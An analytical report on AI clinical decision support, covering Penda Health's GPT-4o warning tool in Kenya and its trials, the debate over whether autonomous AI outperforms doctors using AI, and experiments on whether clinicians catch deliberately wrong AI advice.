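The first version of Penda's AI tool, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but some clinicians skipped it when a case seemed familiar. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to click the button, so the second version runs automatically.

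*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the warning software works. Each time the clinician finishes with the main complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarise local guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

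Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the decision, which triggers another check, or leave it as it is.

In an example from OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis but overlooked a blood result that showed anaemia. After the AI pointed out the result, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart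 defect.

Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also made the red warnings less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history, because clinicians would learn to ignore them if too many popped up.

### The 2025 study by Penda and OpenAI

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with AI and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579, apparently because someone swapped two digits in the size of the AI group.

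A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, which began in March, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI and treatment errors 13% less common.

Those percentages don't show how common the errors were. The study also reports one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 13.9. Combined with the percentages, these figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without AI and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without AI and 49% with it. The physicians who judged the records often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error, but they didn't know who had used AI, so this should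 not have favoured either group.

The tool had much less effect in February. Penda ran it silently for the clinicians without access to count the warnings they would have received. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the AI group and told each clinician in that group how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

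Clinicians with AI also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which a first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because Penda also fixed software delays in February.

The clinicians kept final authority, but their employer, Penda, had started counting how often they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they had good reason. This put pressure on them to agree. The pressure probably helped, because Penda had reviewed the red warnings and found most of them sound. With a less accurate tool, it could encourage automation bias.

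The study found no clear benefit to patients. When staff phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Staff also filed 12 safety reports, two of which concerned deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who could not see the tool's red warnings. An infant with low oxygen died early in the rollout, when the warnings did not always appear on screen. Reviewers thought clinicians might have prevented both deaths if they had seen and followed the warnings. The reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm.

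OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the records and helped to analyse the results. Random assignment and blind rating limit the bias this could introduce, but OpenAI had an interest in a favourable result because the study measured the value of its own product.

### The randomised trial

A team that included Penda staff and researchers from Kenya and Britain ran the next study and published the results in Nature Medicine as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and the global health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice to develop the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

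The team randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Between April and July 2025 it enrolled 9,691 patients, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. Research assistants who did not know the group assignments phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each case came from. The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits.

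The table gives adjusted odds ratios, which compare the odds of each result with and without AI after allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians. A ratio above 1 means the result was more likely with AI. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the difference could be due to chance.

| Measure | Type | Odds ratio with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-rated diagnosis | Process | 1.74 | 1.28–2.36 |
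| Better-rated treatment plan | Process | 1.71 | 1.25–2.34 |
| More complete notes | Process | 1.68 | 1.24–2.27 |
| Correct antibiotic use | Process | 0.86 | 0.48–1.55 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Outcome | 0.77 | 0.55–1.08 |
| Hospitalisation or death | Outcome | 0.77 | 0.30–1.94 |

In the trial, the records (a process measure) clearly improved, but treatment failure (the outcome) did not change by a statistically significant amount.

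University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was therefore slightly higher with AI, although the odds ratio indicates lower odds of failure. NPR reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant.

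The adjustment matters because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If treatment failed more often at clinics where more of the patients were in the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was. Still, a result that changes direction after adjustment is weak evidence that the tool helped.

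The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher odds, so it does not rule out a useful benefit. The researchers estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. If that estimate is right, using the tool in all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits would prevent about 2,000 failures a year. The language model cost four cents per patient, which would be about $8 for each failure prevented, excluding other costs.

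The trial could not reliably detect an effect of that size, because the team had designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its senior researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

### Why better records may not have helped patients

Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever the clinician did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's announcement. About 98% of patients treated without AI had no treatment failure, which supports his point. In the earlier study, physicians had found treatment errors in more than half of the records from the same network. The two studies used different patients and definitions, but the gap is so large that most of those errors probably caused no problems that appeared within two weeks.

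Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The panel judged 716 of these responses not clinically justified. Since only 232 warnings were ignored, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of those 716 cases. Clinicians in the trial were given no added incentives to use the tool, whereas those in the 2025 study were coached to act on its warnings.

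*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar problem in an earlier review of the first version. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that clinicians had changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of them. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice. The 58% figure may overstate how readily they accepted bad suggestions. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often failed to flag an error already in the notes, so a clinician who "followed" its advice may only have kept the original plan.

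The outcome may also have missed real benefits. Two weeks is too short to show most of the harm from untreated high blood pressure, and the main benefit of finding an infant's heart defect may come years later. Patients' accounts can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. The same expectations could affect whether patients returned with unresolved symptoms, which was part of the trial's definition of failure.

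Care may also have seemed to improve more than it did because clinicians kept better records. The AI prompts clinicians to write more, and they could copy its suggestions into the notes. By the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI and 490 without it. A clinician who had always asked about vomiting might have started writing down the answer only after getting the tool. In the trial, the tool did not significantly change antibiotic or antimalarial prescribing, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so some prescriptions probably changed, perhaps to cheaper drugs.

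The data most directly support two explanations, that treatment failure was rare and that advice went unused. Both would make a benefit hard to detect even if the AI's advice were excellent.

### What the trial can show about final authority

The trial compared clinicians who had AI advice with clinicians who did not. Clinicians made the final decision in every group, so the trial can't show whether patients would do better or worse if clinicians lost that authority. Ranji nevertheless cites it in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* as a warning that better processes may not improve outcomes. Ranji is replying to a JAMA article that predicts better care from AI alone.

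At Penda, the AI checks the clinician's work and the clinician decides whether to accept the correction, so a correct warning helps only if the clinician accepts it. The panel's ratings suggest that clinicians often used this authority badly when they responded to red warnings. But 42 of the 1,000 warnings were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an AI with final authority would have acted on those too.

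The AI also depended on the clinician for information, since it could analyse a heart rate or a blood result only after someone had recorded it. In three of the 12 safety reports from 2025, the tool could not have changed the outcome because the record lacked a necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete. An autonomous system would need another way to examine patients, and neither study tested one.

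Penda could look for a larger benefit without giving the AI any authority. For example, it could require clinicians to give a reason or consult a colleague before dismissing a red warning, and test whether fewer patients then came to harm. Requiring consultation would limit the individual clinician's authority, but people would still make the decision.

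## Whether AI alone does better than doctors using AI

Penda's clinicians left much of the AI's good advice unused, so patients might do better if nobody could overrule the AI. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla say they think this is probably true for much of the work doctors do that isn't manual.

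### The argument and its authors' interests

The essay argues that generative AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. It predicts that the gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. It also argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it will be better than the two together, because a doctor who can overrule the AI will introduce more errors than they remove.

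Axios quotes the essay's forecast that AI will be ready to do such tasks alone in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". The forecast leaves out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures.

Two of the essay's four authors, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Vinod was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal runs. Both could profit if regulators and insurers accepted care from AI alone. Emanuel is a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. Doctors have the opposite interest, since many earn their living from these five tasks. The AMA, the essay's most prominent critic, represents them.

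### How AI compares with doctors at the five tasks

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) report the main results that the essay cites.

| Task | AI | Physicians | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a medical history | 85% rated favourably (AMIE) | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
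| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in 60% of 377 cases (OpenAI's o3) | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Complex written cases |
| Choosing tests | Correct diagnosis about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost (Microsoft's system) | – | 56 difficult cases |
| Choosing treatment | Appropriate in 90% of cases (AMIE) | 37% | Simulated consultations |
| Managing chronic disease | Best insulin dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Patients with type 2 diabetes |

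Some of these comparisons put the doctors at a disadvantage. In the Microsoft study, they worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors would do with a difficult case. The insulin trial is the only one in the table with real patients. Part of the AI's advantage there may have come from being available every day, whereas a doctor may adjust the dose only at appointments. Patients benefit either way, but the result doesn't show that the AI had better judgement.

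A few recent studies found that physicians did as well as AI or better, for example in diagnosing an intermittent irregular heartbeat. The essay also dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that showed no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them tested older versions of ChatGPT. Yet it relies on a trial of GPT-4, which is also outdated. Using that trial to judge whether AI can beat doctors is defensible, because a newer model should manage what an older one could, but using it to judge how well doctors use AI is harder to defend, since they may work differently with a better model.

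The best evidence on diagnosis comes from the Boston hospital that later tried AMIE in its clinic. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) used the records of 76 emergency patients at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen them, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians each listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians rated the lists without knowing which came from the AI, and usually said they couldn't tell.

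On arrival, o1 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. On admission, when the record held more information, o1 reached 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. The differences were statistically significant on arrival and at a second point before admission, but not on admission.

Two physicians are a small sample, and everyone worked from text without seeing the patient. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions are often more about who needs treatment first and where to send them than about the exact diagnosis. In a separate set of training cases, the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

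There is therefore good evidence that AI matches or beats doctors at diagnosing from a written record. For taking a history and choosing treatment, most of the evidence comes from simulations. When AMIE planned treatment for real patients in Boston, reviewers found its plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians' but less practical.

### Doctors with AI compared with AI alone

Many researchers expected that an AI that beats unaided doctors would do even better with a doctor's help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) mentions a "fundamental theorem of informatics", which holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone, but a 2024 trial cast doubt on this idea.

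In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six written cases, either with GPT-4 or with only their usual resources. The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned them in training. Graders who didn't know which doctors had used AI scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The researchers also ran GPT-4 alone on each case three times.

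*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a similar trial in which 92 physicians made treatment decisions in five written cases.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked on the same six cases as in the 2024 trial, but with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. It analysed the case, compared its conclusions with the clinician's, criticised both and invited discussion. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, while others had to give their own answers first.

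| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *GPT-4 assistance*, treatment decisions | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues, clinician's opinion first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87% |

The scores in the first two rows are medians and the rest are averages.

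The 2024 trial is the clearest support for the JAMA essay. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 16 points lower than GPT-4 alone and hardly better than doctors without it. The trial did not examine why. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the proposed explanations include that doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, and dismissed correct suggestions, but nobody has tested these explanations.

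These explanations have different implications for who should have final authority. If doctors dismissed correct suggestions, they did worse because they could overrule the AI. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined over several attempts, so if the doctors wrote poor prompts, they may never have received answers that good. Better software could fix poor prompting without taking any authority from doctors.

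The 2026 trial gives some support to this more hopeful explanation. Clinicians using the collaborative version came within two to five points of the AI alone, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. However, about 39% of these clinicians already used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial, so the new design may not fully explain the result.

The result doesn't prove that doctors with AI are as good as AI alone. The preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI's score is based on only 30 answers. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two ways of working, so it could easily have missed a gap of a few points.

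The AI's second opinion was also a weak check on the clinician's diagnoses, because it often repeated them. In a sample of cases where the AI had already seen the clinician's answers, its own analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently first. When it had not seen any answers, its analysis matched a clinician's three diagnoses only 3% of the time.

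On treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, though neither did well. Across the three trials, doctors using AI did much worse than AI alone in one, and slightly worse or no worse in the other two, so a doctor's involvement does not always worsen the results.

### When the final say lowers accuracy

The essay's broader evidence is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. In more than 95% of the combinations it examined, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. It measures differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scores can be compared.

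On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
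|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These figures don't show how many errors people corrected (c) or how many correct answers they wrongly overrode (o), but the break-even formula limits both. In 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 73 right and 27 wrong. The final score fell to 69, so people must have overridden four correct answers, plus one for every error they corrected. If they corrected nine errors (c = 33%), they overrode 13 correct answers (o = 18%). The break-even point would then be about 65%, so these people would lower the accuracy of any AI that scores above that.

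In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors to reach 90% accuracy. If they corrected 20 (c = 74%) and overrode three correct answers (o = 4%), the break-even point would be about 95%. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, but people were better at telling when it was wrong about the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

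The AMIE trial came closest among the medical studies to counting both the AI diagnoses that physicians' edits improved and those they worsened. The edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

In *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. His arithmetic is sound, since a doctor who caught half of that AI's errors would still lower its accuracy by wrongly overriding more than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers. But o1 was right about 67% of the time when emergency patients arrived. At that accuracy, a doctor who caught half the errors could wrongly override almost a quarter of the correct answers without lowering overall accuracy. If the doctor ignored o1 and decided independently, accuracy would fall, because both physicians in the o1 study were less accurate than the AI.

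The essay also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, and it was strongest among experts. This would make senior doctors, whom hospitals might otherwise choose as supervisors, more likely to override AI when it is right.

The essay also cites a review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of clinicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. This supports the essay less than it may seem to, because doing no better than AI may waste the doctor's time but is different from making care worse. The review's abstract, which HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) reproduces, also concludes that medical AI can improve clinicians' performance.

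### Newer evidence and ways to divide the work

Most of the AI in the 2024 meta-analysis was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published a paper in *AutoAnalysis* covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

AI agents found the review's papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The review's comparison with AI alone uses only 171 of the 1,955 results. Still, it closely matches the pattern in the earlier, conventional meta-analysis.

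People and AI together tended to do better when they handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. But it fits the Swedish breast screening trial, where the AI helped radiologists detect cancers and also had the separate task of setting how many radiologists read each scan.

The JAMA essay makes an exception of radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors there, but one study complicates that exception. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure. Seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. The output helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the model was confident.

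Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran that study, proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its opinion only when they were unsure. Doctors would give up the final decision in the cases the AI reads. The proposal depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which was not true of AMIE in the Boston clinic.

### When patients use chatbots by themselves

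In most of the studies of AI alone, a clinician had already examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and written them down. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat their result as support for diagnosis without a physician's oversight. An AI that replaced the doctor would have to get those facts from the patient.

In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well members of the public handled medical questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbots performed well on their own, but people using them did far worse. According to UCSF CODEX's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants*, the chatbots did not improve people's decisions and sometimes made them worse. People left out important information, the chatbots' answers were inconsistent or easy to misunderstand, and users didn't always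 follow correct advice.

The trial shows that a high score on written cases doesn't guarantee equally good results with a patient at home. By the essay's logic, though, the fault lay in combining a person with an AI. A chatbot that led the interview might get fuller information than one that waited for questions, and AMIE's results with actors and clinic patients suggest that this can work. Better interviewing would not stop patients from ignoring good advice, but patients ignore good advice from doctors too.

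### The replies from doctors

Sumant Ranji, who directs CODEX, a programme on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, objects that the essay relies on process measures. Hospitals spent decades scoring themselves on such measures and found that better scores did not always mean better care. Some of the processes had little effect on health, and the scores left out things that matter to patients, such as trust and communication. He cites the Kenyan trial as a recent example.

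This is a strong objection to replacing doctors now. It applies equally to the claim that patients are safer when a doctor has the final say, since none of these trials measured whether this improved patients' health.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, also objected that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded trials and that some contradicted the essay's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article. His point about simulation is fair, but his point about blinding is weaker because the graders in both diagnosis trials and in the emergency study did not know whose answers they were reading.

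Whyte told Axios he doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also argued that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and needs human judgement and intuition as well as accurate diagnosis, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

A patient with chest pain needs people to examine them, run tests and perhaps operate, and the essay accepts that AI can't do physical procedures. Judgement and intuition, however, should lead to better decisions, and a trial could check whether they do. If doctors' intuition improved on the AI's decisions, doctors with AI should have done better than AI alone in the trials above. They did not, although a written case gives doctors little to base their intuition on.

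The physician Robert Wachter accepts more of the essay's case, agreeing in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI will eventually be able to make sense of messy real cases. But he thinks the essay neglects the other things doctors bring to a visit, which he expects patients to keep valuing. Vinay Prasad, who finds the essay's argument plausible, replies that a patient who needs comfort doesn't necessarily need it from an oncologist. An AI working with a kind and capable nurse might suit some patients better. The value of human contact is a good reason to keep people in medicine, but it doesn't show that those people must be doctors or must be able to overrule a diagnosis.

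UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who both worked on the 2024 trial, believe clinicians must stay accountable for treatment even if AI becomes better at diagnosis. They argue that someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result, and that greater accuracy won't enable AI to do this. Their position is compatible with letting AI make the final diagnosis while a clinician and the patient decide on treatment.

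### The forecast for 2030

AI's rapid improvement on written cases is well documented. Brodeur and colleagues report that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on the five treatment cases where the earlier GPT-4 scored 42%. On 70 published diagnostic cases, GPT-4 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview in 88.6%. Newer models have replaced both, so current AI probably does better.

Doctors will be using the better AI too, so AI alone won't necessarily pull further ahead of them. None of these studies tested doctors using o1. The gap would widen if doctors overrode good advice as often as before, or if deskilling made them worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. It could narrow if software improved how doctors and AI work together, as it seems to have done between 2024 and 2026.

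The essay compares medicine to chess. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone were stronger than the best teams of people and computers. But a chess program is given the whole board, while a medical AI may not be told that the patient has stopped taking the tablets. The comparison fits tasks best when the record contains nearly everything that matters.

Both the 2030 date and the claim that removing doctors will improve care are forecasts. The cardiologist Eric Topol said that the argument for AI's superiority "remains unproven" because the studies weren't based on real-world medicine. Emanuel told Southwick that too few studies had taken place in real clinics, which he blamed on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. He also wants better data on how often doctors get diagnoses wrong, without which nobody can say how accurate an AI must be to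 replace them.

In a later Khosla Ventures essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author call for experiments that put AI in control. They disclose that doctors supervise the AI at Khosla's son's company, which might save money if it no longer needed them. A trial could settle the dispute by randomly assigning real patients to doctors, to doctors with AI, or to AI whose decisions stand, and then comparing the three groups' health. Answering Ranji's objection would require much the same comparison. The AMA's policy that AI should not make decisions autonomously seems to rule out the third group, but a trial without that group could not show whether the policy protects patients.

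## Whether doctors catch wrong AI advice

A doctor's power to reject AI advice protects patients only if the doctor notices when the advice is wrong. Most comparisons of doctors and AI reveal little about this, because they report a single score across all cases. Some researchers have therefore deliberately put errors into the advice, so they know which recommendations a doctor should reject.

### A trial with planted errors

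*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half, chosen at random, saw the original recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

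Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

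These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

However, the trial had no group without AI. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation also went without a correct one, so part of the gap may come from lacking that help rather than from automation bias. The trial also can't show whether the 20-hour training course helped, because every physician had taken it. Even after the course, and with an average of 12.5 minutes for each case, physicians still missed many errors.

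### Wrong suggestions in mammography

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, measured more directly how many errors experts catch. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

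*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results by experience. The last column gives the break-even point from the earlier formula, above which review lowers accuracy. For this calculation, correct ratings after a wrong suggestion count as errors caught (c), and incorrect ratings after a right suggestion count as wrongful overrides (o).

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
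|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 72% |

The simulated AI was right in 28 of the last 40 cases, or 70%. At these rates, review by very experienced radiologists would raise its accuracy by about one percentage point, while review by inexperienced ones would lower it to about 62%. Experience more than doubled the share of errors caught, but even the most experienced group missed more than half.

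A rating that is off by one step may not change the woman's care, so the table probably exaggerates the harm from wrongful overrides. The experiment also tested trust in a fictitious product. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists using a real and much more accurate system found more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it.

### When the AI withholds its advice

If doctors follow wrong advice, one remedy is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Engineers call this selective prediction, and it is closely related to escalation by confidence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) tested it with 259 US clinicians who treat hospital patients.

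The clinicians read nine cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient can't breathe well enough. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the lung disease COPD, any combination of these, or none. They decided separately whether to give antibiotics, diuretics and steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions. They had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, half saw all of the AI's predictions, and the rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any prediction the researchers had withheld.

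The researchers chose when the AI deferred. They already knew the diagnoses, so they withheld every wrong prediction, plus a few correct ones to make the test more realistic. An AI in a hospital would have to defer based on its own confidence, which is a much less reliable guide. The table covers only conditions where the researchers judged the prediction potentially harmful.

| Measure | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
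|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions reduced the errors they caused, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they would have without AI. In 100 decisions about patients who have a condition and 100 about patients who don't, clinicians without AI would miss 31 treatments and give 40 unnecessary ones, for a total of 71 errors. Seeing wrong predictions would raise the total to 96 (41 missed and 55 unnecessary). Withholding those predictions would bring it down to 83 (42 missed and 41 unnecessary), entirely because clinicians would give fewer unnecessary treatments.

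The clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to confirm beforehand that deferral did not mean this. The conditions for which they saw a prediction may also have come to mind more easily. Compared with no AI, missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but by only two points among those who had. The researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

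The study had planned to focus on diagnosis, where the pattern was weaker. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 62% with the prediction withheld. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, which could be due to chance. The rise in missed treatment was statistically significant, and delaying antibiotics for pneumonia can be more dangerous than giving an unnecessary course.

Of the AI's 135 predictions, 28 were wrong. The other 107 were right 91% of the time on average, and clinicians who saw them made the correct treatment decision 81% of the time, up from 76% without AI. A rough average over all 135 gives 73% for clinicians alone, 74% for the AI alone, 75% for clinicians who saw every prediction and 77% for clinicians who were not shown the bad ones. These differences are small and uncertain, but they suggest that when clinicians saw every prediction, good advice helped about as much as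 bad advice hurt.

### Colonoscopy and deskilling

The experiments above measured how doctors respond to AI over an hour or so. Over months, deskilling could make errors harder to catch.

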